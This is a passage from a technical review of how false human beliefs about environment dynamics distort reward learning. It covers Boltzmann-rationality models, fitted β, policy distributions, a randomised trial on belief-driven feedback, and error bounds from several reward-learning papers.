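Skalse and Abate's result on wrong dynamics, by contrast, covers nearly every plausible human model, Boltzmann or not. Two teachers on the platform show why. Anna, the teacher described so far, doesn't mind edges but fears a fall. Beth also believes that the robot might fall, but she considers a fall no worse than arriving. She dislikes the edge itself, with a penalty of 10.6. Both value the edge path at −4.6 and take the detour 96% of the time. With the kerb actually in place, the edge path would be better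 for Anna and the detour would be better for Beth. A learner that sees only their choices and assumes that both know about the kerb must infer the same reward for both, so it will be wrong about at least one of them.

Skalse and Abate expected that a slightly wrong model of the dynamics would still give a roughly right reward, but left the question open. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, shows that this is not always true. It measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1. However small the difference between the dynamics the learner assumes and those the teacher acts on, for some rewards the learner cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, which the paper describes as nearly orthogonal. On the platform, a belief that is off by one in a thousand is enough to reverse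 the choice if the penalty for a fall is more than about 4,000.

That is a worst case, and it assumes the reward can take any form. Both papers note that a learner might avoid this by considering only a restricted set of rewards, such as those in which nothing carries a penalty of 4,000. The restriction helps only if the set includes the teacher's real reward.

### Slips average out and beliefs repeat

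Suppose the learner estimates a teacher's dislike of edges from many trips, with β correctly fixed at 0.5. A teacher who knows about the kerb takes the detour by accident on 12% of trips. The learner's estimate of her dislike will be about 0 ± 0.6 after 100 trips and about 0 ± 0.06 after 10,000. The accidental detours do not mislead the learner, because its model predicts about that many.

For the teacher who fears a fall, the estimate is about 10.6, give or take 1.1 after 100 trips and 0.1 after 10,000. The margin shrinks as it did for the other teacher, but the estimate stays wrong by 10.6. A strong prior belief in the truth would delay this error only briefly. Each detour multiplies the odds in favour of the nonexistent dislike by about eight, so seven detours in a row outweigh prior odds of a million to one against it.

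*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that, under technical conditions, Bayesian updating with a misspecified model still converges to the parameter values whose predictions are closest to the data. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. In *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) notes that more data weakens the influence of a bad prior but generally does not correct a bad model.

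When no reward fits all of the teacher's choices, the one that fits best can be odd. Suppose the teacher makes half her trips on the platform and half across an open floor, where the two paths again take four and eight steps but there is no edge. On the floor she takes the longer path 12% of the time. A learner that can adjust only the reward per step must fit both this 12% and the 96% on the platform with a single number. It settles on +0.08 per step, which predicts 54% in both places, and infers that she hardly cares how far she walks. More trips will only increase its confidence in this inference.

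Jewson reviews several repairs for misspecified models, but they do not solve this problem. A popular one raises the likelihood to a power below one, so that each observation counts for less. The learner then becomes confident more slowly, but it still settles on the same reward, because that reward still fits best. Other methods limit the influence of outliers. The teacher's detours make up 96% of the data, so these methods would instead discount the few trips on which her thumb slipped and the robot took the better path.

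Collecting data from more people helps only if their beliefs err in different directions, and many false beliefs are widely shared. If most drivers underestimate inertia, as the research cited by Reddy and colleagues suggests, a hundred drivers will skid in much the same way.

### The exponential is not to blame

The Boltzmann rule describes this teacher exactly if the values in it are the ones she believes in. With −4.6 for the edge path and 2 for the detour, β = 0.5 gives the 96%. The same β predicts that she would still choose the detour 57% of the time if it took 14 steps, but only 6% of the time if it took 20.

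The false-belief model also predicts that she will detour less once someone shows her the kerb. Her value for the edge path rises from −4.6 to 6, and her detours drop from 96% to 12%, with β and every reward unchanged. A learner that has attributed the 10.6 difference to the reward predicts no change, because it assumes she already knew about the kerb.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) applies the Boltzmann rule to an agent that is still learning what its actions are worth. At each step, the agent chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(β × its current estimate of the action's value), rather than using the true value. The paper points out that "Boltzmann rationality is not itself a model of learning or exploration"; it represents a failure to pick the best option according to a given set of values. Learning requires a separate assumption that the estimates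 approach the true values, with a total error that grows more slowly than the number of steps.

That assumption suits a person who gets regular feedback on their beliefs. The teacher on the platform gets very little, because her belief makes her avoid the edge path, where she could test it. She takes that path about four times in 100 trips, always by accident. Four safe crossings would not surprise her much, since even with a 10% risk each time, she would have a 66% chance of crossing safely all four times.

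### Fitting β to the person

The learner in the example did not measure β, and neither do most real systems, which leave it at 1 or pick a convenient number. If researchers fitted β to each person, a low value might at least keep the learner from taking a confused teacher too literally. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea and found that it often works.

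Ghosal and colleagues simulated teachers moving around a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles towards a goal in one corner. The learner had to infer how much reward each of four colours carried. In an initial calibration phase, each teacher pursued four rewards that the learner already knew, giving five pieces of feedback for each, and the learner chose the β that made this feedback most likely. It then received five more pieces of feedback about an unknown reward. The researchers compared this "fitted" learner with a "default" one that assumed β = 1 and an "oracle" that had a perfect model of the teacher. They scored each by its regret, the share of the achievable improvement over random behaviour that a robot would miss by following the inferred reward.

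When the teachers really were Boltzmann-rational, the fitted learner did about as well as the oracle, and far better than the default one if the teachers were noisy. Assuming too high a β turned out to be much worse than assuming too low a one. The paper gives three reasons:

- If the teacher chooses perfectly, the true reward is among the best explanations of the data whatever β the learner assumes, so a β that is too low does not lead it away from the truth.
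- The higher the assumed β, the more confident the learner becomes in whatever reward the feedback seems to favour.
- If the teacher makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises.

The last of these is easy to see on the platform. Under the true reward, a single detour has a probability of 12% if the learner assumes a β of 0.5, 1.8% at a β of 1, and about two in a billion at a β of 5. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise erring on the low side when β is uncertain. However, they found that assuming too low a β also did slight harm when they measured how close the inferred numbers were to the true ones, instead of how well a robot would behave.

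They then gave the teachers systematic biases, using methods from Chan and colleagues, on top of Boltzmann noise with β = 1. Short-sighted teachers discounted the future too heavily. "Extremal" teachers gave too much weight to the most intense moments of a trip. Fitting β reduced regret for both, though often not to the oracle's level. For teachers with both biases, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 for the oracle.

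Optimistic and pessimistic teachers were the exception. These teachers overrated or underrated the chance of a good outcome, which Ghosal and colleagues simulated by changing the transition probabilities that the teachers used for planning:

P̃(s′ | s, a) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) × exp(τ × value of ending up in s′)

A positive τ makes the teacher optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. Of the biases studied, this is the only one that is a false belief about the dynamics, and the only one for which fitting β brought no improvement. Regret rose as τ moved away from zero, whichever β the learner used.

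Part of the explanation is that no single β described these teachers. The best-fitting value stayed nearly constant across rewards for the short-sighted teachers but varied for the optimistic ones, so a value from the calibration phase did not carry over to other rewards. When teachers were very optimistic or pessimistic, a Boltzmann model could not match their behaviour under any reward. Ghosal and colleagues do not treat this explanation as a general rule. For extremely short-sighted teachers, β was stable and the fit was good, but the fitted learner still did worse than the oracle because every reward explained the behaviour about equally well.

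The teacher on the platform shows why a β fitted in one place does not carry over to another. Calibrating on the platform gives a β of 0, and the learner will ignore everything she does, including her sensible choices elsewhere. Calibrating on the open floor gives 0.5, and the learner will trust her completely when she gets to the platform. If one calibration trip in four is on the platform, the fitted β is 0.18, which is too low for the floor and too high for the platform.

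A lower β can even make the mistake larger. In Ghosal and colleagues' experiments, all rewards had the same overall size, so a lower β could only make the learner less sure. When the size of the reward can vary, the learner has to explain the same 96% with a weaker link between value and choice, so it infers a larger difference in value. At a β of 0.18, it needs a difference of about 18.7 between the two paths, up from 6.6, and the dislike of edges that it wrongly infers more than doubles.

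Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, aged 21 to 58. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards, and the researchers fitted β on four of the rewards before testing the learner on the fifth. They deliberately made demonstrating hard by having participants steer a dot with the arrow keys at six steps a second. If a participant didn't press a key in time, the dot kept sliding in its last direction. Comparing two finished paths was easy, because participants had no time limit and saw a count of the steps spent on each colour. Fitting β improved the results for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people were nearly perfect. The gain was clearest when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to ask for (p = 0.0001), because it could tell from the fitted values that this group's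 comparisons were more reliable than their demonstrations.

This is decent evidence, though from a small group, that β is worth measuring when people make mistakes in carrying out their intended actions. It is a weak test for false beliefs because participants could see the value of every colour, the instructions explained the sliding, and they could practise for as long as they liked. Some may still have misjudged how far the dot would slide, but the main difficulty was acting on what they knew.

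The method also requires people to adopt an assigned goal, which Ghosal and colleagues call its main limitation and say may be difficult in some settings. They suggest that a learner could instead estimate β alongside an unknown reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), however, states that β is not identifiable without a calibration reward. That is true when the size of the reward can vary, but in the grid it was fixed. The ethics statement in Ghosal and colleagues' paper warns against "simply forcing robots to view all human behavior as β-rational".

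### A low β as a warning light

Some roboticists interpret β differently. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) uses the Boltzmann rule to predict where a person will walk, but treats β as "model confidence" instead of rationality. A low β then means that the robot's model predicts the person poorly, whether or not the person is acting rationally.

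Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, apply the idea to reward learning. In their example, someone pushes a robot arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table, but none of the rewards the robot considers depends on distance to the table. The robot estimates β together with the reward. If β is low for every reward it considers, the robot infers that none of them explains the push and learns little from it, or nothing if β = 0.

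This makes sense for the learner that already knew the rewards on the platform. The teacher was not choosing at random, as its fitted β of 0 implied, but that value was still a sign that the model was missing something. It did not identify what was missing, so the learner discarded her behaviour instead of correcting for her false belief.

The learner that infers the rewards gets no warning, because a dislike of edges worth 10.6 explains the teacher's choices perfectly at a normal β of 0.5. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may be able to explain a person fairly well with a wrong reward and treat the remaining discrepancy as slight noise, and that this becomes more likely the more kinds of reward it can consider. They think that much more varied input would eventually expose the error. In the platform example, the learner would need to observe the teacher somewhere her belief about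 edges and a dislike of edges lead to different choices, such as the walkway with the railing.

### Habits in place of slips

Another reply keeps the randomness but changes what is random. Instead of adding new noise on every trip, the Boltzmann policy distribution of Laidlaw and Dragan applies the exponential once, to a person's whole policy, so that odd choices recur:

p(π) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of π)

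The distribution is hard to compute, because a policy specifies probabilities for every action in every state. To approximate it, Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes in the current state and a long list of random numbers. Each list makes the network behave as a different policy, and the network is trained both to score highly and to produce a wide variety of policies. To predict what a person will do, they infer which lists are consistent with what the person has done so far. In a small test world, where an agent walks back and forth around an obstacle to pick apples, one number came to control which side the agent took on the way to the tree, and another controlled which side it took on the way back. After a few moves, the model could predict which side the agent would choose next time.

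The test with real players used recordings of the cooking game *Overcooked*. In all three kitchens, the ordinary Boltzmann model was no more accurate than random guessing. The policy distribution used no human data except the current game, which lasted about three minutes, yet it was nearly as accurate as a model trained on many recordings of people playing in the same kitchen.

An appendix qualifies the comparison. Players stood still most of the time, so a model can score well simply by predicting that they will. Largely for this reason, a version with no information about the players' goals seemed to rival the best models. With the "stay" actions removed, the ordinary Boltzmann model improved, but the policy distribution and the trained model were still better, and the trained model was slightly more accurate than the policy distribution.

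The researchers also trained artificial partners that used one of the two models to predict their human teammates' behavior. Partners based on the policy distribution did consistently better than those based on the ordinary rule when teamed with a simulated player that imitated real ones. Partners that could remember their teammate's earlier moves did only about as well as partners that could not. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that partners with memory may be harder to train. If so, the test gives little evidence about whether adapting to a teammate's habits is useful in practice.

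On the platform, the policy distribution would correct the first learner's predictions. After a few detours, it would expect more of them without concluding that the teacher chooses at random. But it would treat the detours as a habit that she happened to pick up for no reason. The model ranks policies by what they achieve under the real dynamics, so "always take the detour" remains a poor policy that a few people have by chance. The model therefore gives no reason to expect her to drop the habit when someone points out the kerb. Laidlaw and Dragan also say that their model assumes people are close to optimal most of the time, and that it may do badly with someone who is far from optimal.

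They tested prediction and cooperation with a known reward, and left reward learning to future work. They expect their model's better predictions to lead to better inferences, and argue that a model that cannot explain people's behavior when their reward is known has no chance of recovering an unknown reward. This seems right as a criticism of the ordinary rule. It is less clear whether their own model would recover the right reward from someone with a false belief, and the platform suggests a mixed answer.

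A simple version of the model has only two policies, "always edge" and "always detour", each scored by its value on a single trip with β = 0.5. Under the true reward, 12% of people would have the detour habit, compared with 96% under the reward with the invented dislike. One observed detour therefore favours the invented dislike by about eight to one, as before. Further detours add no evidence because they come from the same habit, so the odds are still about eight to one after 1,000 trips. The learner favours the wrong reward but doesn't become certain of it.

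This protection weakens once the teacher acts in more than one place. Laidlaw and Dragan start from a distribution in which, given the reward, her behaviour in each state is independent of her behaviour in every other state. If she avoids the edge on three separate platforms, the learner counts three unlikely habits, and the odds in favour of a dislike of edges rise to about 530 to one. A single false belief about edges would explain all three detours, but the learner can represent that explanation only if it models how the robot moves separately from how the teacher thinks it moves. Even then, it would have to distinguish such a belief from a genuine dislike.

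## Experimental evidence that false beliefs shape human feedback

The teacher on the platform is invented, but psychologists have found that many real people make similarly systematic mistakes about how the world works.

### Misjudging motion and chance

In 1981 the psychologists Caramazza, McCloskey and Green asked college students to draw the path of a weight after someone cuts the string of a swinging pendulum. Three quarters of them got it wrong, according to *The methodology of testing naive beliefs in the physics classroom* (Donley and Ashcraft, 1992). About a third thought that a weight cut loose at the very end of its swing, where it is briefly still, would fall in a curve, when in fact it would drop straight down. Careless drawing would not have produced the same mistake so often. Donley and Ashcraft found that physics courses correct some beliefs of this kind, but how much they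 help varies a lot with the problem and the group of students.

Pencil drawings may overstate how confused people are about physics. *Tangled Physics* (Croom and Firestone, 2024) recounts that people were much more accurate when researchers animated the pendulum and asked them to catch the weight by moving a cup. Some psychologists conclude that people have a roughly correct mental model of physics and that many of their errors come from noisy perception. If that were generally true, errors in judging motion would be closer to the random error that the Boltzmann rule was designed to model.

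However, *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* (Vicovaro, 2023) reviews many cases where the errors persist in realistic tasks. In one, people walked in a straight line holding a ball and tried to drop it onto a target on the floor. About half let go directly above the target and missed, because the ball kept moving forward as it fell. Similarly, Croom and Firestone found that people could not tell strong knots from weak ones in photographs or videos, even when diagrams showed how the strings crossed, and often ranked the knots in the wrong order instead of guessing at random.

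Thompson's review *Illusions of Control* (1999) reports that people also commonly overestimate their control over outcomes, even when those outcomes are pure luck, particularly if they are personally involved and know which outcome they want. Someone steering a robot towards a goal meets both conditions.

Psychologists long thought that the act of choosing produces an illusion of control, so that people trust a lottery ticket more if they picked it themselves. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people, in which choosing rarely had this effect. When people did favour the option they had chosen, it was because some of them already believed that identical options differed. In *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?* (2024), Monson, James and colleagues told 3,064 people that one of three boxes held a dollar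 and that each box was equally likely to hold it. About 22% still gave the boxes unequal odds, and picking a box themselves made no difference. Thompson's account may therefore be wrong about the cause, at least where choice is concerned, but a sizeable minority of people hold false beliefs about chance, even just after being told the truth.

### One goal and two descriptions of the ground

None of these people were teaching a machine. Reddy and colleagues' study of people flying a simulated lunar lander comes closer, as does an experiment in which beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which driving videos people preferred. The most direct test is the randomised trial that Shaheen and colleagues presented at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in August 2026. They tested whether changing people's beliefs about the dynamics, but not the goal, changes the feedback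 they give.

The 211 participants helped plan routes for a cartoon elf called Elfie, who had to reach a cookie without falling into a hole. The researchers made 20 maps, each a grid of 6 by 12 tiles with between 12 and 25 holes, and worked out good routes for each map under two sets of dynamics. On stable ground, Elfie never slips. On slippery ground, she has a one-in-three chance of slipping towards the hole whenever she is on a tile next to one. The rewards were the same for both: 10 for the cookie, −1 for each step and −100 for a hole. Each step onto a tile beside a hole therefore adds no expected penalty on stable ground, but adds about 33 on slippery ground, which is enough to justify a long detour.

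All participants first saw pictures of both dry grass and ice, and the researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of these settings. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely Elfie was to slip on each of two plans, one along the cliff edge and one well away from it. They also drew routes of their own. The ratings and routes gave the researchers a baseline for each person's beliefs and habits.

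Next came a message announcing new information, which the researchers also assigned at random. One version told participants to relax because the ground was stable and the edges were "completely safe". The other told them to be careful because the tiles were "extremely slippery" and sloped towards the cliffs. Both messages described the ground and avoided recommending a route, since the researchers did not want people simply to follow orders. Participants then rated the edge plan again and played three games:

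- In the comparison game, they chose between two routes, one based on the best plan for stable ground and the other on the best plan for slippery ground.
- In the correction game, they dragged points on a route that the computer had already planned.
- In the intervention game, a variation on the off switch, they placed up to five obstacles. Elfie's plan stayed the same up to the obstacle, and the computer replanned the rest.

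Each game had a practice map and five scored rounds, and the order of the games was random. In the correction and intervention games, three of the five starting routes did not suit how the ground looked, so participants could not do well by accepting every route.

Participants never saw Elfie carry out a plan. Seeing her slip or cross safely would have changed their beliefs during the experiment, and the researchers could no longer have told which belief shaped each piece of feedback.

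To put all three games on one scale, Shaheen and colleagues measured how far each participant's routes lay from the two kinds of reference route:

caution = (distance from stable-ground routes + 125 − distance from slippery-ground routes) / 2

The number 125 is the distance between a straight route and one that follows the edge of the map. Someone who plans as if the ground were slippery gets a high score. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that a difference of 1 equals one standard deviation, a measure of how much participants' scores varied.

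### From instruction to belief to feedback

The researchers used a *mediation analysis* to estimate how much of the instruction's effect on feedback passed through people's beliefs about the danger. The analysis first estimates how much the instruction changed people's ratings of the danger. It then estimates how much feedback differed between people who read the same instruction but rated the danger differently. Multiplying these two numbers gives the effect that passed through belief, called the *indirect effect*. The *direct effect* is the instruction's remaining influence among people with the same rating.

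| | Grassy setting | Icy setting |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the "stable" message on perceived danger | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Effect of perceived danger on caution | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect (95% interval) | −0.593 (−0.920 to −0.292) | −0.327 (−0.547 to −0.149) |
| Direct effect | −0.475 | −0.662 |

In the grassy setting, people who read that the ground was stable rated the edge about 1.3 standard deviations less dangerous than people who read that it was slippery. Each additional standard deviation of perceived danger went with feedback that was about 0.45 more cautious. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about −0.59, which is negative because the reassuring message made the feedback less cautious. The interval for the indirect effect excludes zero in both settings, so chance is an unlikely explanation in either.

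The direct effects were also significant. The direct and indirect effects add up to about one standard deviation in each setting. The measured belief accounts for a little over half of that total on grass and a third on ice.

There are several possible explanations for the rest. A single rating from 1 to 5 is a crude measure of what someone believes about a whole map, so some of the belief's real influence was probably counted as part of the direct effect. Some participants may have been cautious because a message in capital letters told them to be careful, whatever they thought about the tiles. Shaheen and colleagues add that planning a route may have felt harder when the ground was dangerous, but they did not measure this difficulty. The trial can't separate these explanations.

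Because the researchers assigned the messages at random, the messages must have caused the differences in belief and feedback between the two groups. It is less certain that the beliefs caused the differences in feedback, because the researchers did not assign beliefs at random. A nervous person might rate the edge as dangerous and also avoid edges out of habit, so the rating and the avoidance would go together even if neither caused the other. The baseline ratings and routes allowed the researchers to correct for some differences like this, but probably not all. It is therefore very likely that describing the same ground differently changes the feedback people give in pursuit of the same goal, and fairly likely that much of this change happens because they believe the description.

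The trial by Shaheen and colleagues shows that teachers' beliefs influence the feedback they give. The researchers did not train a learner on this feedback, so the trial does not measure how wrong an inferred reward would be.

The messages were also much more extreme than most real-life misunderstandings. Participants read that the edges were either completely safe or extremely slippery, whereas a driver may misjudge the grip of a wet road only slightly. On the platform, believing in a 4% risk was enough to change the teacher's preferred path, but the trial did not test such small errors. The sample was also narrow, with 97% of participants affiliated with Arizona State University and an average age of 20. Students are unlikely to be the only people who act on their beliefs, so the narrow sample is a weak reason to doubt that beliefs affect feedback at all, but a better reason not to expect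 effects of the same size in, say, experienced machine operators.

### Changing the kind of feedback

People gave more cautious comparisons, corrections and interventions when they thought the ground was slippery. The researchers found no significant difference between these types of feedback in how strongly beliefs or instructions affected the results.

Shaheen and colleagues conclude that switching from one type of feedback to another would not remove errors caused by false beliefs. Ghosal and colleagues' learner asked for whichever kind of feedback people give most reliably. This is a sensible way to reduce slips, which depend on how hard it is to express a preference. But someone who thinks that Elfie will fall off the edge has the same reason to reject the edge route when comparing two pictures as when dragging a line.

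The paper's abstract goes too far in calling the relationship "invariant across visual contexts", because a test that finds no difference does not prove that the effects are equal. The indirect effect was 0.267 larger on grass than on ice, with a 95% interval from 0.641 larger to 0.102 smaller. This is consistent with no difference, but also with a much stronger belief effect on grass. The data do support the weaker claim that the effect exists in both settings.

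### Whether watching would correct the belief

Shaheen and colleagues argue that false beliefs will often persist outside the experiment, even though teachers there can usually see what happens when a robot acts, because a cautious teacher can prevent the robot from ever trying the action that would prove them wrong. If the teacher on the platform had an off switch, for example, she could stop even the accidental trips along the edge. She would never see a fall, and she might well conclude that the switch had prevented one.

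Experiments on learning from experience give this argument some support. Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *The road not taken*, had people draw balls from two bags with identical contents. The researchers secretly arranged the first 16 draws so that one bag looked better. Participants then made 84 draws of their own, with about 300 people playing for gains and another 300 trying to avoid losses. People who faced occasional losses started out thinking, on average, that the favoured bag was 9 percentage points more likely to give a harmless ball, and they still put the difference at 7 points when they finished. They had plenty of evidence against this belief, since they had taken about 40% of their draws from the other bag. When losses were common, people explored more and the false belief practically disappeared.

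In the version with frequent gains, the false belief shrank from 10 points to 4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Vanlooy and colleagues conclude that false beliefs last longer when people are trying to avoid harm, as someone afraid of a cliff edge would be. But 4 points and 7 points are not far apart, so their experiments are only modest evidence that losses cause the false belief to last longer.

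Psychologists call a false belief that persists despite long experience a *learning trap*. Avoidance is one cause. *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) identifies selective attention as another, where people stop looking at the features that would show them their mistake. People in the experiments kept falling into this trap even when the researchers changed the task in ways that should have helped.

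Watching can even create false beliefs. In the experiments described in *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* (2020), people often reported controlling events they had not influenced, mainly when their actions happened to coincide with the outcomes. A teacher who nudges a robot just before it steadies itself could easily think the nudge was necessary.

A robot could try to help by crossing the edge safely while the teacher watches. Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2025) tested a similar remedy in *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps*. People who had learned to avoid good options observed a partner who followed the best possible rule. This helped a significant number of them escape the trap, but most did not, largely because they could not infer the partner's rule from the partner's choices. A robot's demonstration might be easier to interpret if the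 teacher can see its wheels touch the kerb and stay on the platform. Elfie never took a step in Shaheen and colleagues' trial, and they leave it to future work to test whether people who watch her cross safely would change their minds or attribute it to luck.

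## How large the error in the inferred reward becomes

Shaheen and colleagues' trial shows that false beliefs change people's feedback. To measure how far this feedback misleads a learner, researchers would need to know what the teacher really wants, which they don't know for real people. Chan and colleagues note that experimenters who tried to find out would have to make assumptions about how people report their wants, and those could also be wrong. Most work therefore relies on proofs and on simulated teachers with known rewards. The results appear to conflict. Chan and colleagues found that a learner with the wrong human model can do worse than if it had learned nothing, while Hong and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model.

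### Biases written into the equation for value

Chan and colleagues build their biased teachers by changing the equation for the value of a state:

V(s) = max Σ T(s′ | s, a) [r + γ V(s′)]

Here r is the reward for the move, and the sum and the maximum run over next states and actions, as in the equation for Q. For the illusion of control, they replace the real dynamics T with

Tₙ(s′ | s, a) = T(s′ | s, a)ⁿ / Σ T(s″ | s, a)ⁿ

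An n above 1 produces the illusion of control, and a very large n makes the world look completely predictable. If n is below 1, the person underrates their control, and at n = 0 every possible outcome looks equally likely. For optimism, they use the formula that Ghosal and colleagues later adopted, with ω in place of τ and r + γ V(s′) as the value of an outcome. If two outcomes are equally likely and one is worth one unit more, a person with ω = 3.16 believes the better one has a 96% chance.

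An optimist's false beliefs depend on the reward, whereas someone with an illusion of control has the same false beliefs whatever they want. If a prize moves from one end of a corridor to the other, the optimist becomes overconfident about reaching that end instead, so no fixed set of internal dynamics describes the optimist across different goals.

The main experiment used 20 randomly generated problems, each with ten states and two actions. Each action could lead to either of two next states. Three states carried a reward, each with four possible sizes, which gives 64 candidate reward functions. The learner watched 3, 15 or 30 moves and updated its beliefs by exact Bayesian calculation, so none of its errors came from approximations. Chan and colleagues scored it by its *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward. Log loss is 0 for a learner that is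 certain of the true reward and 4.16 for one that has seen no moves and gives each candidate a probability of 1/64.

They then had the learner assume that every teacher was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, whatever the teacher's actual bias. The resulting log loss could be higher than the prior's, in which case the learner would have done better to ignore the teacher. The increase in log loss from using the wrong model was also much larger than the differences in log loss between biases when the learner modelled each one correctly.

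A β of 10 makes such a result easier to get. If a teacher's action looks worse by one unit of value under the true reward, a learner with this β gives it a probability of about one in 22,000. After a few such actions, the learner almost rules out the true reward. A learner with β = 0 would keep its prior, so it could never do worse than the prior. The finding therefore gives strong reason for caution about using the Boltzmann model with a fixed, high β, but it doesn't show that every noisy model does worse than the prior.

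Log loss also rises sharply when a learner is confidently wrong. A learner that gives the true reward a probability of 90% half the time and one in a million the other half has an average log loss of about 7. This is well above the prior's 4.16, even though the learner picks the right reward far more often than random guessing among 64 candidates would.

Chan and colleagues also gave the learner the right type of bias but the wrong strength, such as an optimist's model with the wrong ω. In many cases the learner still inferred the reward much better than with the Boltzmann model. Even modeling a person who looks only a few steps ahead as someone who discounts the future too heavily, or the reverse, helped. This is encouraging because no one will know a real person's exact ω.

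### When a bias reveals more than perfect planning

A bias can make a teacher more informative than a perfect planner if the learner models it correctly. In Chan and colleagues' random problems, every bias they tried had this effect at some strength, except one that distorts how people perceive gains and losses. After 30 moves, the most informative teachers were optimists with ω = 3.16. The next most informative had n = 0.1 in the formula for the illusion of control. This value describes the opposite of that illusion, so these teachers treat an 80% chance as about 53%.

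This happens because a perfect planner often acts the same way under many different rewards. In a small grid of slippery ice, where falling into a hole subtracts 10 from the reward, a perfect planner standing beside a hole steps away from it whichever of two prizes is larger. An optimistic planner takes the risk and heads for the larger prize, so a learner that models the optimism can infer which prize is larger.

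Short-sightedness had the same effect in a simulated driving task. A driver had to merge between two other cars, and the learner had to infer which of four weights the driver placed on keeping up speed. Before it saw any driving, the learner's log loss was 1.386. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way for all four weights, so the learner learned practically nothing and its log loss was 1.383. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake when the weight on speed was high enough, and this reduced the log loss to 0.690.

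The learner in this task had an exact model of how far ahead each driver planned. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a learner needs a precise model of a bias to gain from it, rather than just limit the damage. They suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task. This would give the learner a known bias, but it would do nothing about the false beliefs people already have.

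### What happens as the human model improves

Hong and colleagues ask whether a more accurate human model reliably leads to a more accurate inferred reward. Their learner chooses the single best-fitting set of reward parameters, θ̃. They measure the reward error as the squared distance between θ̃ and the true parameters, θ*, and the human model's error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's real action probabilities and the predicted ones.

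One of their theorems shows that when actions vary continuously, like the position of a lever, even a tiny error in the human model can make the inferred reward badly wrong. For any data set and any human model, there is a teacher who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, in every state and under every reward, yet the reward the learner infers from that teacher has more than half the largest possible squared error.

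The proof constructs this teacher by adding narrow spikes of probability at exactly the actions in the data set. Suppose a teacher generally wants the lever near 0 but greatly overvalues a tiny range of positions around 1. If the learner sees only one push and it falls in that range, the learner concludes that the teacher wants the lever at 1. The range is so narrow that the teacher's pushes almost never land in it, so Hong and colleagues consider the case unlikely in practice. That seems right, because people's biases don't depend on which data a learner happens to collect.

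Their positive result requires an assumption called *strong log-concavity*. If one plots the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameters, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. Then, on average over data sets,

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the error in the human model, averaged over the states the teacher visits.

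The bound follows from comparing how well θ̃ and θ* fit a large amount of data. The learner chooses θ̃ because it fits best. No reward can fit better than a perfect description of the teacher's behaviour, which fits better than the true reward θ* by D, so θ̃ fits better than θ* by at most D. Because of the curvature, if θ* is at distance d from θ̃, it must fit worse by at least cd²/2. Therefore cd²/2 cannot exceed D, which gives the bound.

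When the error comes from false beliefs about the dynamics, Hong and colleagues also show that

D ≤ 2 |A| R_max Δ / (1 − γ)²

Here |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible reward. Δ is the largest gap between the teacher's beliefs and the learner's assumption about them, where each gap is the sum of the differences in probability over all the next states of an action. With four actions, a maximum reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and Δ = 0.1, D is at most 80. If c is 1, the squared error in the reward is at most 160.

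This figure is too large to be useful. If the unknown reward is a single number between −1 and 1, its squared error can't exceed 4. A Δ of 0.1 means that the teacher misjudges the chance of an outcome by only five percentage points, but the bound drops below 4 only when the misjudgement is less than an eighth of a percentage point. Because the bound is on the squared error, making the dynamics error 100 times smaller makes the bound on the error itself only ten times smaller. The theorem supports the claim that a sufficiently accurate human model leads to an accurate reward, but it is little help in judging how accurate the model has to be.

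Log-concavity can also fail in simple cases. Roughly, it requires that once an action becomes less attractive as the reward parameter increases, it never becomes more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give an example on a three-by-three grid where going up is best if the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. They warn that someone who relies on the bound when the assumption fails could infer a catastrophically bad reward without knowing it.

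### Simulated pilots and ten real ones

Hong and colleagues tested whether the error behaves as their theorem predicts. In three small grid worlds, a simulated teacher could head for a distant goal past patches of lava or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. The learner had to infer the value of the goal, which was 3. Moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time, but the teacher believed this happened less often and so was too willing to risk the lava. The error in the inferred reward grew with the error in the human model, but less than proportionally. The inferred reward was much more sensitive to the false belief in one grid than in the other two. The teacher's behaviour also changed more in that grid, so the change in behaviour predicted the reward error better than the size of the false belief did.

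The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer where the pad was. Some of the simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the thrusters push the lander sideways and fell short of the pad. Others had not finished learning to fly.

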